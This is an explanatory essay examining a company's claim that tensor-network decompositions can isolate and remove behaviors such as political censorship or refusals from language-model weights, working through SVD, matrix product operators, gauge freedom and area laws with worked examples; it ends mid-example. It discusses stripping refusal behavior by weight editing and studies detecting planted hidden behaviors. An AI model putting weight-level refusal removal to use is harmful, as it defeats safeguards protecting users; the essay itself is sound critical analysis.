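# Whether tensor-network decompositions of transformer weights can localize and isolate learned behaviors

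## The question and the ideas it rests on

In November 2025 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced that it had used tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics, to find and remove the weights behind political censorship in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. The company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) says the method allows it to "isolate and remove weights tied to specific learned behaviors".

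Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and R1 has 671 billion of them. A tensor network rewrites a large table of these numbers as several small linked tables, and developers mostly use it to make models smaller. Multiverse Computing claims that it also shows which weights do what. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) repeats the claim for two newer models. Judging the claim requires some background on where a model keeps its weights, how it comes to refuse a question, and what mathematicians mean by the "important" part of a matrix.

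### Where the weights sit

R1, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a "residual stream", a shared channel that carries information between layers. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

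A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens through several "heads" that work in parallel. Each head has a query matrix and a key matrix, which together determine how much one token draws on another, and a value matrix and an output matrix, which determine what the head copies across. The other part, the MLP or feed-forward network, works on each token separately. In the modern form described in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), two matrices expand the token's vector to between two and four times its length, a nonlinear function lets some of the resulting numbers through and suppresses others, and a third matrix shrinks the result back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the expanded middle are the MLP's neurons. MLPs typically hold about two-thirds of a model's weights. With a stream 4,096 numbers wide and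 a threefold expansion, each of these matrices has about 50 million entries.

### Fine-tuning and refusal

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to show how the model should answer. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights but not the architecture, so anyone with both versions of the model can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. This fine-tuning difference is the obvious place to look for a behavior that fine-tuning added.

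Refusal is the standard example of such a behavior. A chat model declines to explain how to build a bomb largely because its developers fine-tuned it to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions whose answers the models did not know. Training on the safety refusals first left models with much weaker general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. So even a deliberately installed refusal can affect a model's other abilities.

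The word "largely" is needed because pretraining also contributes to refusal. The LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* describes tests of three models before chat fine-tuning. On average, they refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Commenters suggested that developers may have filtered the pretraining text for safety or generated some of it with earlier chat models. The fine-tuning difference may therefore contain only part of what makes a model refuse.

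Thinner evidence suggests that political censorship also comes from training after pretraining. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to copy a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. When the suspect was the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics scored four to five standard deviations above ordinary ones. They scored less than two above for DeepSeek-7B, a far smaller model than R1. A comparison of Llama 2 before and after its chat training showed no such spike. The censorship signal was much weaker than the signal for behaviors deliberately planted in the same study, and this kind of comparison cannot establish that the censorship was intentional.

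Further training can also reduce refusals by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning seven chat models on Alpaca, a benign instruction-following dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. This complicates the R1 claim, because Multiverse followed its cuts with "healing", or retraining to restore lost accuracy. If a model refuses less after both steps, the healing may be the cause.

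### The best small copy of a matrix

A single entry of a weight matrix rarely means much, since every output number mixes all the input numbers. The singular value decomposition (SVD) regroups the entries into pieces that are easier to rank. It writes a matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a direction in the input, and each u is a direction in the output. Each singular value σ is the factor by which W stretches the corresponding v. The v's are perpendicular to one another, as are the u's, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. Each term is a "rank-one" matrix, which maps one input direction to one output direction. The number of terms, r, is the rank of W.

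A 2 by 2 matrix shows the whole procedure. Take the one on the left:

```
[ 3  1 ]     [ 2  2 ]     [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]  =  [ 2  2 ]  +  [ -1   1 ]
```

The matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), a stretch by 4, and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), a stretch by 2. Those are its two singular directions, and the matrices on the right are the corresponding pieces. Truncation drops the smaller piece and keeps the matrix of 2s, so the error is the dropped piece. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √4 = 2, which equals the dropped singular value.

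According to the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no other rank-one matrix comes closer. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, ⅓) also has rank one and reproduces three of the four original entries exactly, yet its error is 2.67. In general, keeping the k largest terms gives the closest matrix of rank k, and the squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. A rank-512 approximation of the 50-million-entry matrix from earlier takes about 8.4 million numbers to store. Tensor methods apply the same result to rearranged matrices. Tarasov and colleagues describe one that rearranges the entries of a matrix into a different matrix, truncates the SVD of that matrix, and then reverses the rearrangement.

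Now suppose the little matrix belongs to a model, and some unwanted behavior depends on the difference between its two inputs. Truncation removes the behavior, since (1, −1) now gives (0, 0), and leaves the response to (1, 1) unchanged at (4, 4). The commercial claim needs roughly this situation. If the behavior instead depends on the first input alone, both pieces contribute to it. The full matrix sends (1, 0) to (3, 1), which is the sum of (2, 2) from the large piece and (1, −1) from the small one. Dropping either piece damages the behavior without removing it, and does equal damage to anything that depends on the second input. The theorem ranks pieces only by size, so it is not enough to determine which case applies to a real model.

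### Localizing and isolating

Localizing a behavior means showing that it depends on a few identifiable components of the model. Isolation is stricter because it requires separating those components well enough that removing them removes the behavior and little else. For example, zeroing every MLP in a chat model would stop its refusals but not isolate them, because the model would also lose the ability to write a sentence.

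A successful edit doesn't prove that the editor found where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the model's internal state at a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Then they rewrote each fact by changing an MLP matrix in one layer, and repeated this at different layers. The average success score was 99% at the layer editors normally use, and above 96% at every other layer tried except the last. The tracing results were almost unrelated to where editing worked well. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results accounted for only another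 0.1 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit does not show that the edited location was necessary, or that the same change could not have been made elsewhere. The same caution applies when a model stops refusing political questions after someone alters its weights.

### Four tests

A claim to have localized and isolated a behavior should therefore meet more specific conditions, four of which recur in interpretability research: concentration, specificity, a matched control and invariance.

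Concentration requires that few components carry the behavior. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a good way to check this. The researchers set a small group of neurons to zero to see whether the model's prediction changes. Then they silence the other neurons in the same layers, except for some that are always active, to see whether the group can sustain the prediction on its own. They also confirm that those layers matter for the prediction, since otherwise the second result would mean nothing. There is no agreed threshold for "few", so a claim of concentration should state how many components are involved.

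Specificity requires that removing those components spare other behaviors. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured something close to this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each task they identified the components that mattered most, removed them, and recorded the fall in accuracy. They then compared it with the fall on the same task after removing the components that mattered for each of the other tasks. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, the difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components. A task suffered about as much from losing another task's parts as from losing its own. With single neurons the difference rose to between 27 and 29 points, but then a new problem appeared: the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of those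 important for any one example. Neither unit gave a stable set of parts that belonged to one task. (Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, is one suspected reason.)

A matched control tests whether removing any comparable amount of a model would have had the same effect. Li and Subramani compared each removal with the removal of a random set of components of equal size and the same mix of types. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), disabling the attention heads that the researchers had identified lowered their measure of cultural binding by 12 to 24% in four models. They also disabled 100 random sets of heads in each model, and none had as large an effect.

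A further control for tensor networks is an ordinary matrix layer of the same width, because any structure found in the tensor network might also appear in the ordinary layer. It did in one small test. In *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and scored how strongly each internal feature favored a single digit. The tensor-network layer averaged 0.83 and the ordinary layers averaged 0.93. Two of the three researchers work at Multiverse, so the result is harder to dismiss as coming from a rival.

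Invariance, the least intuitive of the conditions, means that a finding about a model should hold for all of the many sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Under this rotation, the singular values of each matrix stay the same and its singular directions turn with the stream. Other changes to the weights do affect the SVD. If one multiplies a row of a head's value matrix by ten and divides the matching column of its output matrix by ten, the head's output stays the same, but the singular values of both matrices change, and so may the choice of which piece is smallest and is removed first. In a tensor network's chain of small tables, one can also insert a matrix and its inverse between two neighboring tables,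 which changes both tables but not their product. Someone who claims that a particular table stores the refusals has to show that the claim still holds after such a change.

Equivalent rewritings are one source of ambiguity, and competing explanations of the same network are another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation of how the networks computed simple logical functions. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behavior, and a single algorithm could match different parts of one network. Explanations of large language models are unlikely to be less ambiguous.

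Good compression alone passes none of these tests. Hamreras and colleagues also shrank a digit-recognition network from 63,050 parameters to 19,002, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.8%. The result helps show how much of the network was redundant, but not which parameters recognize a seven. Overall loss can stay low even when a behavior is spread across all the remaining parameters, so low loss is not evidence that the behavior is concentrated. It also doesn't show that the tensor network was responsible, unless an ordinary method does worse at the same size, and it doesn't single out one of the many equivalent descriptions of the weights.

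A good compression score can most easily mislead about specificity. Showing that the model still does everything else is at most half of the test, and the score shows this only for what the benchmarks cover. A high score on mathematics and general knowledge shows that the discarded pieces contributed little to those subjects. Refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square could have vanished, survived or become erratic without changing that score.

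## How a weight matrix becomes a chain of small tensors

For a language model's large matrices, developers usually choose a tensor network called a matrix product operator (MPO), which stores a matrix as a chain of small arrays called cores. According to the review *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026), physicists and numerical analysts developed such chains independently. Physicists used them to describe quantum systems of many particles, and numerical analysts, who call them tensor trains, used them to handle very large arrays. Building an MPO requires only the SVD, repeated on rearranged versions of the matrix. The rearranging changes which parts of the matrix count as small enough to drop.

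### Cutting up the matrix

Hamreras and colleagues use a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns as their example. If we number the rows and columns from 000 to 999, every row number has three digits, i₁i₂i₃, and so does every column number, j₁j₂j₃. The first step pairs the digits by position, so the weight in row 472 and column 906 gets the label (4,9), (7,0), (2,6). Each pair can take 100 values, so this step rearranges the million weights into a 100 by 100 by 100 cube without changing any of them.

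The standard algorithm, TT-SVD, then cuts the cube apart from one end to the other. Javanmard, Pandit and Mardani (2026) set it out for transformer weights in *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition*. For the cube it runs as follows:

1. Flatten the cube into a matrix with 100 rows, one for each value of the first pair, and 10,000 columns, one for each combination of the other two pairs.
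2. Take the SVD of this matrix. It has at most 100 singular values. Keep the 20 largest and drop the rest.
3. Store the 20 matching left-hand directions as the first core, an array of 10 by 10 by 20, or 2,000 numbers.
4. Multiply the 20 singular values into the right-hand directions. This leaves a remainder with 20 rows and 10,000 columns. Move the second pair over to the rows, which gives 2,000 rows and 100 columns.
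5. Take the SVD again and keep 20 singular values. The left-hand directions become the second core, of 20 by 10 by 10 by 20, or 40,000 numbers.
6. The remainder, 20 by 100, becomes the third core and adds another 2,000 numbers.

The three cores hold 44,000 numbers in place of a million. The index that joins two neighboring cores is a bond index, and the number of values it takes is the bond dimension, usually written χ. Here χ is 20 at both bonds. To recover a weight, one multiplies the matching entries of the cores and sums over both bond indices, α and β:

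W[i₁i₂i₃, j₁j₂j₃] ≈ Σ A[i₁, j₁, α] · B[α, i₂, j₂, β] · C[β, i₃, j₃]

Once the digits are fixed, this is a row of 20 numbers times a 20 by 20 matrix times a column of 20 numbers. A chain of L cores works the same way:

W[i₁…i_L, j₁…j_L] ≈ Σ A⁽¹⁾[i₁, j₁, α₁] · A⁽²⁾[α₁, i₂, j₂, α₂] · … · A⁽ᴸ⁾[α_L₋₁, i_L, j_L]

If the l-th row digit takes m_l values and the l-th column digit takes n_l values, the l-th core holds χ_l₋₁ · m_l · n_l · χ_l numbers, where χ is 1 at the two ends of the chain. The size of the whole MPO is the sum of the core sizes. For the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with the same χ at both bonds, this is 100χ + 100χ² + 100χ.

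| Bond dimension χ | Numbers stored | Rank-one terms an ordinary SVD could store in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 6 |
| 20 | 44,000 | 22 |
| 50 | 260,000 | 130 |
| 100 | 1,020,000 | 510 |

At χ = 100 the chain reproduces the matrix exactly but takes up more space than the matrix. Valverde and colleagues point out that all the saving comes from truncation. The last column gives a fair comparison for each MPO, which at χ = 20 is an ordinary rank-22 approximation.

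The formula also shows that each number in an MPO contributes to many weights. The 20 numbers that the first core holds for the pair (4,9) enter all 10,000 weights whose row number starts with 4 and whose column number starts with 9. Changing a single number in any of the three cores can change 10,000 weights. Because the cores are multiplied together, setting one core to zero makes the entire matrix zero, so a core cannot be removed the way an attention head can. Truncation instead removes one or more directions in a bond, along with every product that involves them.

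Real layers rarely have such convenient sizes, so someone has to choose how to split them. Javanmard and colleagues chose factors that multiply to the exact dimension and are reasonably balanced in size. They worked with PicoGPT, a small teaching model with about a million weights. They split both the 128 rows and the 128 columns of its attention matrices into 8 × 16, which at χ = 8 shrinks a matrix from 16,384 numbers to 2,560. The output matrix has 65 rows, one for each character in the vocabulary. They split those rows into 5 × 13, which groups the characters into five blocks of thirteen in vocabulary order.

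Tarasov and colleagues note that for a chain of two cores, each way of splitting the indices is a separate approximation problem, and the same matrix can need a different bond dimension in each. What counts as a small piece of the matrix therefore depends partly on how the developer split the indices, which was decided for arithmetical reasons.

### How far off the copy can be

Each SVD along the way gives the best possible approximation of the matrix it works on. Whatever the first cut drops is perpendicular to everything the later cuts handle, so the squared errors simply add up. This leads to a bound on the total error:

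‖W − Ŵ‖² ≤ (sum of squared singular values dropped at bond 1) + … + (the same at bond L−1)

Here Ŵ is the matrix obtained by multiplying the truncated cores together, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm. *Randomized algorithms for computing the tensor train approximation and their applications* (2024) states the bound in terms of the original array, rearranged for each bond before any truncation. A developer can therefore calculate the worst-case error before truncating.

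One can also choose the error first and let it determine the bond dimensions. *A Randomized Block Krylov Method for Tensor Train Approximation* (2023) describes a version of TT-SVD that, for a total relative error of ε and L cores, allows each of the L−1 cuts an error of ε/√(L−1). With three cores and a target of 10%, each cut may introduce an error of about 7.1% of the original matrix's norm. The bond dimensions can then differ, because some cuts need more singular values than others to stay within this limit.

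This guarantee is weaker than the Eckart–Young theorem, under which a truncated SVD gives the best approximation of a given rank. Camaño, Solomonik and Williams explain why in *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions from a workshop. Suppose the best chain with the given bond dimensions has a squared error of ε. That chain is also a low-rank approximation of the matrix as rearranged for any one bond, so the SVD at that bond adds a squared error of at most ε. A chain of L cores has L−1 bonds, so the total squared error is at most (L−1)ε. For three cores, the squared error is at most twice the best achievable, so the error is at most √2 times the best. *A Randomized Tensor Train Singular Value Decomposition* (2017) gives the same factor. The workshop participants knew of no efficient algorithm with a better general guarantee and listed the question as open.

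Developers can often improve on the first pass. Valverde and colleagues describe methods that sweep back and forth along the chain, adjusting the cores as they go, and methods that optimize the cores directly but need more computation. Different methods generally produce different approximations, even at the same bond dimensions, so the discarded part of a matrix depends on the algorithm as well as on the matrix and the split.

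### Many sets of cores for one matrix

Even when the approximation is settled, the cores are not, since one can insert any invertible matrix X and its inverse between two neighbors. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) writes this out:

A · B = A · X · X⁻¹ · B = (AX) · (X⁻¹B)

Physicists call this gauge freedom. At a bond of dimension 20, X has 400 entries. The example has two such bonds, so 800 of its 44,000 numbers reflect only a choice of gauge.

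Rescaling works here as it does between the value and output matrices of an attention head. If X multiplies one of the 20 bond values by 1,000, that value seems to dominate the first core, but the model's output does not change. Large numbers in a core are therefore not evidence that the core or any part of it matters more.

Valverde and colleagues discuss using gauge freedom for privacy. A model's owner can scramble the cores at random, which hides information encoded in individual cores without changing what the model does. They add that this makes the internal structure harder to interpret. It is difficult to see how the same cores could also map the model's behaviors without some further convention.

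One such convention is left-canonical form, in which every core except the last has perpendicular columns of unit length once it is flattened into a matrix. TT-SVD produces this form automatically because the left singular vectors of an SVD are already perpendicular and of unit length. According to *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016), an introductory course on tensor networks, the form fixes the gauge only in part. X must be unitary, which for real-valued weights means a rotation or reflection, but it need not be the identity. *Tensor network manifolds and Riemannian fundamental theorem for tensor networks* (2026) proves that for a well-behaved class of chains in canonical form, no other freedom is left apart from an overall phase. The remaining freedom can still be large, since a rotation in 20 dimensions has 190 free angles.

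A stricter convention aligns the axes of each bond with the singular directions there. *The Tensor Networks Anthology* (2017) describes the result as a set of independent truncated decompositions, one for each place the chain can be cut in two. The alignment fixes each direction up to sign, except that directions with equal singular values can still rotate among themselves.

A localization claim based on an MPO can therefore pass part of the invariance test if it concerns the singular values at each bond or the matrix that results from truncating them, since both are the same in every gauge. A claim that a certain core, or a certain entry in it, stores a behavior is well defined only with a stated canonical form. That form fixes only the gauge, and the developer still chooses how to split the row and column numbers and the order in which to number the neurons.

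### Reading the chain as a stack of layers

Hamreras and colleagues propose the stack representation, a way to look inside an MPO by following an input through its cores one at a time. In the running example, the input is a vector of 1,000 numbers, which the column digits arrange into a 10 by 10 by 10 cube. The first core replaces the column digit j₁ with the row digit i₁ and adds a bond index, producing 20,000 numbers. The second core replaces j₂ with i₂ and the first bond index with the second, again producing 20,000 numbers. The third core replaces j₃ with i₃ and removes the remaining bond index, leaving the 1,000 outputs.

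Each of these steps multiplies a vector by a matrix, as an ordinary layer does, but the matrix is mostly zeros. It can be written using the Kronecker product, P ⊗ Q, which replaces each entry of P with a copy of Q multiplied by that entry. The matrix for the second step is I ⊗ B̂ ⊗ I, where B̂ is the second core flattened to 200 by 200 and each I is a 10 by 10 identity. This matrix is 20,000 by 20,000. It contains 100 copies of the core's 40,000 numbers, and the other 99% of its entries are zero.

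Passing one vector through the three steps takes 4.4 million multiplications, compared with one million for the original matrix, even though the cores hold only 4.4% as many numbers as that matrix. Hamreras and colleagues acknowledge that an MPO does not always run faster.

The decomposition is attractive for interpretability because it produces intermediate numbers between the cores, which an ordinary layer lacks. Hamreras and colleagues suggest that researchers could study these "bond features" much as they study neurons. They also observe that one MPO corresponds to many stacks, because starting from the other end of the chain, or inserting a matrix X and its inverse, gives different intermediate numbers. They regard these stacks as complementary views of one computation.

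That variety makes it harder to localize a behavior. A neuron in an MLP is arguably a real unit because a nonlinear function acts on it separately from its neighbors, so mixing neurons before that function changes what the model computes. An MPO has no nonlinear function between its cores, so one can mix the bond features freely and undo the mixing in the next core. After the first core, each of the 20 bond features also consists of 1,000 numbers, one for every combination of the digits i₁, j₂ and j₃. Experiments can still test whether bond features carry recognizable content, but the experimenter first has to pick a gauge and a way to summarize those numbers.

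### A 4 by 4 example

A 4 by 4 matrix is small enough to work through the whole procedure by hand. Each row number and each column number has two binary digits, so there are two cores and one bond, and TT-SVD needs only one SVD. The rearrangement writes out each of the matrix's four 2 by 2 blocks as a row. *A matrix realignment method for recognizing entanglement* credits this rearrangement to Van Loan and Pitsianis, who used it to approximate matrices by Kronecker products, and applies it to quantum states.

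The identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, rearranges like this:

```
[ 1  0  0  0 ]        [ 1  0  0  1 ]
[ 0  1  0  0 ]   →    [ 0  0  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  1  0 ]        [ 0  0  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  0  1 ]        [ 1  0  0  1 ]
```

The matrix on the left has rank 4, the highest possible. The one on the right has rank 1, so the identity has bond dimension 1. The identity is the Kronecker product of two 2 by 2 identities. A lemma in *Classification of the Entangled States of 2 × L × M × N* (2014) gives the general rule that an invertible matrix is a single Kronecker product exactly when its rearranged version has rank 1.

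Now take the vector u = (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 and the matrix uuᵀ, which keeps the part of an input that lies along u and deletes the rest:

```
[ ½  0  0  ½ ]        [ ½  0  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  0  0 ]   →    [ 0  ½  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  0  0 ]        [ 0  0  ½  0 ]
[ ½  0  0  ½ ]        [ 0  0  0  ½ ]
```

This time the original matrix has rank 1 and the rearranged matrix has rank 4, with four singular values of ½. Aniello and Lupo (2007) derive the same four values in *A class of inequalities inducing new separability criteria for bipartite quantum systems*, for a vector describing two maximally entangled particles. An exact MPO for uuᵀ needs bond dimension 4 and 32 numbers, twice the matrix's 16 entries.

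Suppose a layer should pass its input through unchanged, but training has also given it an unwanted behavior that stretches inputs along u by an extra 20%. Its weight matrix is W = I + 0.2uuᵀ:

```
[ 1.1   0   0   0.1 ]
[ 0     1   0   0   ]
[ 0     0   1   0   ]
[ 0.1   0   0   1.1 ]
```

The singular values at the bond are 2.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The term with the large value contains part of the behavior as well as the layer's proper job, so truncation does not cleanly separate the two, even though the matrix looks ideal for it. Truncating to bond dimension 1 keeps only that term, which turns back into the matrix 1.05I. The layer now stretches every input by 5%. It no longer stretches u more than any other direction, so in that sense the behavior is gone, but a quarter of its strength has spread to all inputs.

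The truncation discards W − 1.05I = 0.2uuᵀ − 0.05I, which mixes the behavior with the layer's ordinary function.

A quarter of uuᵀ merges with the identity because uuᵀ is the sum of four Kronecker products of equal size, one of which is a multiple of the identity. The SVD at the bond cannot separate that multiple from the identity already there, so it combines them into one term. The other three products make up the small terms. Because these have equal singular values, even the strictest canonical form allows them to be rotated among themselves, so none of the three has a fixed meaning.

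An ordinary SVD of W finds the behavior. The singular values are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the direction for 1.2 is exactly u. Lowering the 1.2 to 1 restores the identity with no side effects. Truncation would do the wrong thing here too, because the behavior has the largest singular value. Keeping only that term would preserve the behavior and delete everything else the layer does.

Other behaviors suit the MPO better. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is the Kronecker product of diag(1, −1) with itself, and let the layer be I + 0.1D, where 0.1D is the behavior. The singular values at the bond are 2 and 0.2, and truncating to bond dimension 1 removes exactly the behavior and leaves the identity. An ordinary SVD of the layer has singular values 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and dropping any of its terms damages the layer. Bond truncation can therefore isolate a behavior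 cleanly, but here the behavior has to follow a product pattern in the binary digits of the neuron numbers, be smaller than what the layer should keep, and have factors perpendicular to the factors of the rest.

The same layer also shows why the stricter canonical form matters. In that form, one value of the bond index carries the identity and the other carries 0.1D. A 45-degree change of axes at the bond rewrites the layer as a different sum of two Kronecker products:

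diag(1, 0) ⊗ diag(1.1, 0.9) + diag(0, 1) ⊗ diag(0.9, 1.1)

The matrix is unchanged, and the first core still satisfies the left-canonical condition. But each term now contains half of the layer's proper function and half of the behavior, so deleting either term would remove half of the outputs. A researcher who looked for the behavior in these axes would conclude that it can't be separated, even though it can be separated in the other axes.

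The vector u in the earlier example was an extreme choice, but other vectors commonly cause the same problem. Aniello and Lupo's calculation extends to any rank-one matrix uvᵀ. If u and v are each folded into a table by their digits, the singular values of uvᵀ at the bond are all the products of one singular value from each table. In the 1,000 by 1,000 case, the first bond folds each vector into a 10 by 100 table, which generally has rank 10. The rank-one matrix then needs a bond dimension of 10 × 10 = 100, the maximum possible. If the two directions are random, none of those hundred terms accounts for more than about 3% of the matrix's sum of squared entries. Learned directions needn't be random, and one that factored along the digits would need fewer terms.

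Low rank and low bond dimension are therefore different properties. Hamreras and colleagues note that a full-rank matrix can have small bond dimensions and a low-rank matrix can have large ones. Showing that a behavior depends on a single direction in a model's weights is good evidence for low rank, but it gives no reason to expect that truncating the bonds of an MPO will separate the behavior from everything else.

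## What the physics of truncation predicts for neural network weights

An MPO saves space only if the singular values at its bonds fall off quickly, so that the dropped ones add up to little. The algebra does not guarantee this, but it happens in a large class of quantum systems, and advocates of tensor networks for machine learning expect trained weights to resemble those systems.

### Why truncation works for rows of particles

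Physicists call a particle that can point up or down a spin. A quantum state of a row of N spins assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ᴺ combinations of ups and downs, and the squared magnitudes of these numbers sum to one. Forty spins require about a trillion amplitudes.

To shorten the description, physicists cut the row in two. They arrange the amplitudes in a matrix with a row for each combination on the left of the cut and a column for each combination on the right, and take its SVD. This is the Schmidt decomposition, and it is the same operation as a single cut in TT-SVD. The singular values are called Schmidt values, and their squares p₁, p₂, … sum to one. If only one of them is nonzero, the two halves are independent. Otherwise they are entangled, and the entanglement entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the Schmidt values:

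S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 for independent halves and ln k when k Schmidt values are equal. A weight matrix also has an entropy at each bond once its entries are scaled so that their squares sum to one. The matrix uuᵀ from the 4 by 4 example has four equal singular values at its bond, so its entropy is ln 4, the highest possible for that bond.

Most quantum states are nearly as hard to compress. According to *Beginner's Lecture Notes on Quantum Spin Chains, Exact Diagonalization and Tensor Networks* (2025), a generic state of N spins needs a bond dimension of about 2 to the power N/2, or about a million for 40 spins. But physicists often study ground states, the states of lowest energy, and many of these obey an area law, which means that the entropy of a block grows with the size of its boundary, not its volume. In a row of spins, a block's boundary is one or two points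 however long the block is, so its entropy stays below a fixed constant, as the review *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* (2008) explains.

Hamreras and colleagues trace tensor networks to a 1992 paper by the physicist Steven White on what became the density matrix renormalization group. In *Matrix product states represent ground states faithfully*, Verstraete and Cirac write that White's method amounts to optimizing a matrix product state, which is the same kind of chain as an MPO but stores a vector. They report that typical calculations used bond dimensions of about 200. The method was already in use when they proved that, for a given bond dimension, some chain has a squared error of at most twice the sum, over all cuts, of the squared Schmidt values beyond that limit.

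Hastings (2007), in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems*, then proved the area law for rows of spins that interact only over a limited range and with limited strength, and that have an energy gap, meaning a minimum energy needed to lift the system out of its ground state. For these rows, the total that truncation drops at a cut shrinks at least as fast as some inverse power of the bond dimension. According to the survey *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014), a matrix product state whose bond dimension grows more slowly than the number of spins can still be a good approximation to the ground state of a row with a gap.

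Verstraete and Cirac give an informal explanation. In a row of spins with an energy gap, correlations die off exponentially with distance, so the spins on either side of a long enough stretch in the middle should be almost independent of each other. A change of basis can then divide the stretch into a part entangled only with the left and a part entangled only with the right. The connection between the two sides has to fit within a stretch of fixed length, so a fixed bond dimension is enough.

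They call this a "handwaving argument", and it needs care because, as Hastings shows, some states have exponentially decaying correlations but still have large entanglement. The range of the interactions also matters. *Entanglement and Nonlocality in Many-Body Systems* (2015) cites rows of particles with an energy gap but long-range interactions, in which the entropy grows without limit as the row gets longer. The theorem behind truncation therefore applies to particles that have a definite order and interact mainly with their neighbors.

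### From correlated data to correlated weights

Hamreras and colleagues argue that trained weights should have a similar structure. Real-world data are strongly correlated, so the activations of a well-trained network should keep those correlations, and the weights that produce the activations must preserve them. Relatively small bond dimensions may then be enough. They cite work suggesting that gradient descent aligns the statistics of the weights with those of the data. They concede that converting a finished model into tensor networks may fail if this structure does not emerge during training.

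The last step, from activations to bond dimensions, is the weakest. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a sum of rank-one terms, each the outer product of an input vector and an error vector. If correlated data keep the inputs close to a few directions, the changes will have low rank. But low rank does not imply low bond dimension. Correlated data would lead to small bond dimensions only if the correlations also happened to follow the digits of the neuron indices.

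The few available measurements don't look much like an area law. In *Quantum Large Language Models via Tensor Network Disentanglers* (2024), Aizpurua, Jahromi, Singh and Orus wrote a self-attention weight matrix as an MPO. At one of its bonds, the squared Schmidt values were 0.26, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.24. These are nearly equal, with an entropy within 0.1% of ln 4, so this bond has no small term to drop, and a tiny change in the weights could alter which of the four is smallest. This is one bond in one matrix, but the result comes from a paper by two of the three researchers who made the correlated-data argument, Singh and Orus.

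*Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of query and value matrices followed a volume law away from the middle of the chain. It grew in proportion to the size of the block and could reach the theoretical maximum. The singular values still differed from those of a purely random matrix, so training had left some structure in the weights, but not the kind that allows heavy truncation with little error.

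### Neurons have no fixed order

Entanglement across a cut depends on which particles are on which side. Suppose spins 1 and 2 form an entangled pair, and so do spins 3 and 4. The cut between 2 and 3 separates neither pair, so there is only one nonzero Schmidt value. If someone renumbers the spins so that 1 is paired with 3 and 2 with 4, the same cut separates both pairs and there are four equal Schmidt values. Physicists have a good reason to prefer the first numbering, because it puts interacting spins next to each other.

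The hidden neurons of an MLP have no such natural numbering. Applying the same reordering to the rows of the two matrices that expand the token's vector and to the columns of the third matrix shuffles the neurons without changing the function the model computes, because each neuron still receives the same inputs and sends the same outputs. An MLP with 12,288 hidden neurons has 12,288! possible orderings, a number with about 45,000 digits.

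Training doesn't favor any particular ordering of the neurons in an MLP layer, because developers normally start them all with random weights from the same distribution and the usual training algorithms treat every position alike. Neuron 472 is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 473 than neuron 9,000. Attention matrices are a partial exception because their rows are grouped into blocks by head, so the first digit of a row number can indicate which head the row belongs to.

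The 4 by 4 example shows how much the order can matter. The layer was W = I + 0.2uuᵀ, with the unwanted behavior along u = (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2. Swapping positions 2 and 4 in both the rows and the columns, with matching swaps in the neighboring layers, gives:

```
[ 1.1   0   0   0.1 ]        [ 1.1  0.1  0   0 ]
[ 0     1   0   0   ]   →    [ 0.1  1.1  0   0 ]
[ 0     0   1   0   ]        [ 0    0    1   0 ]
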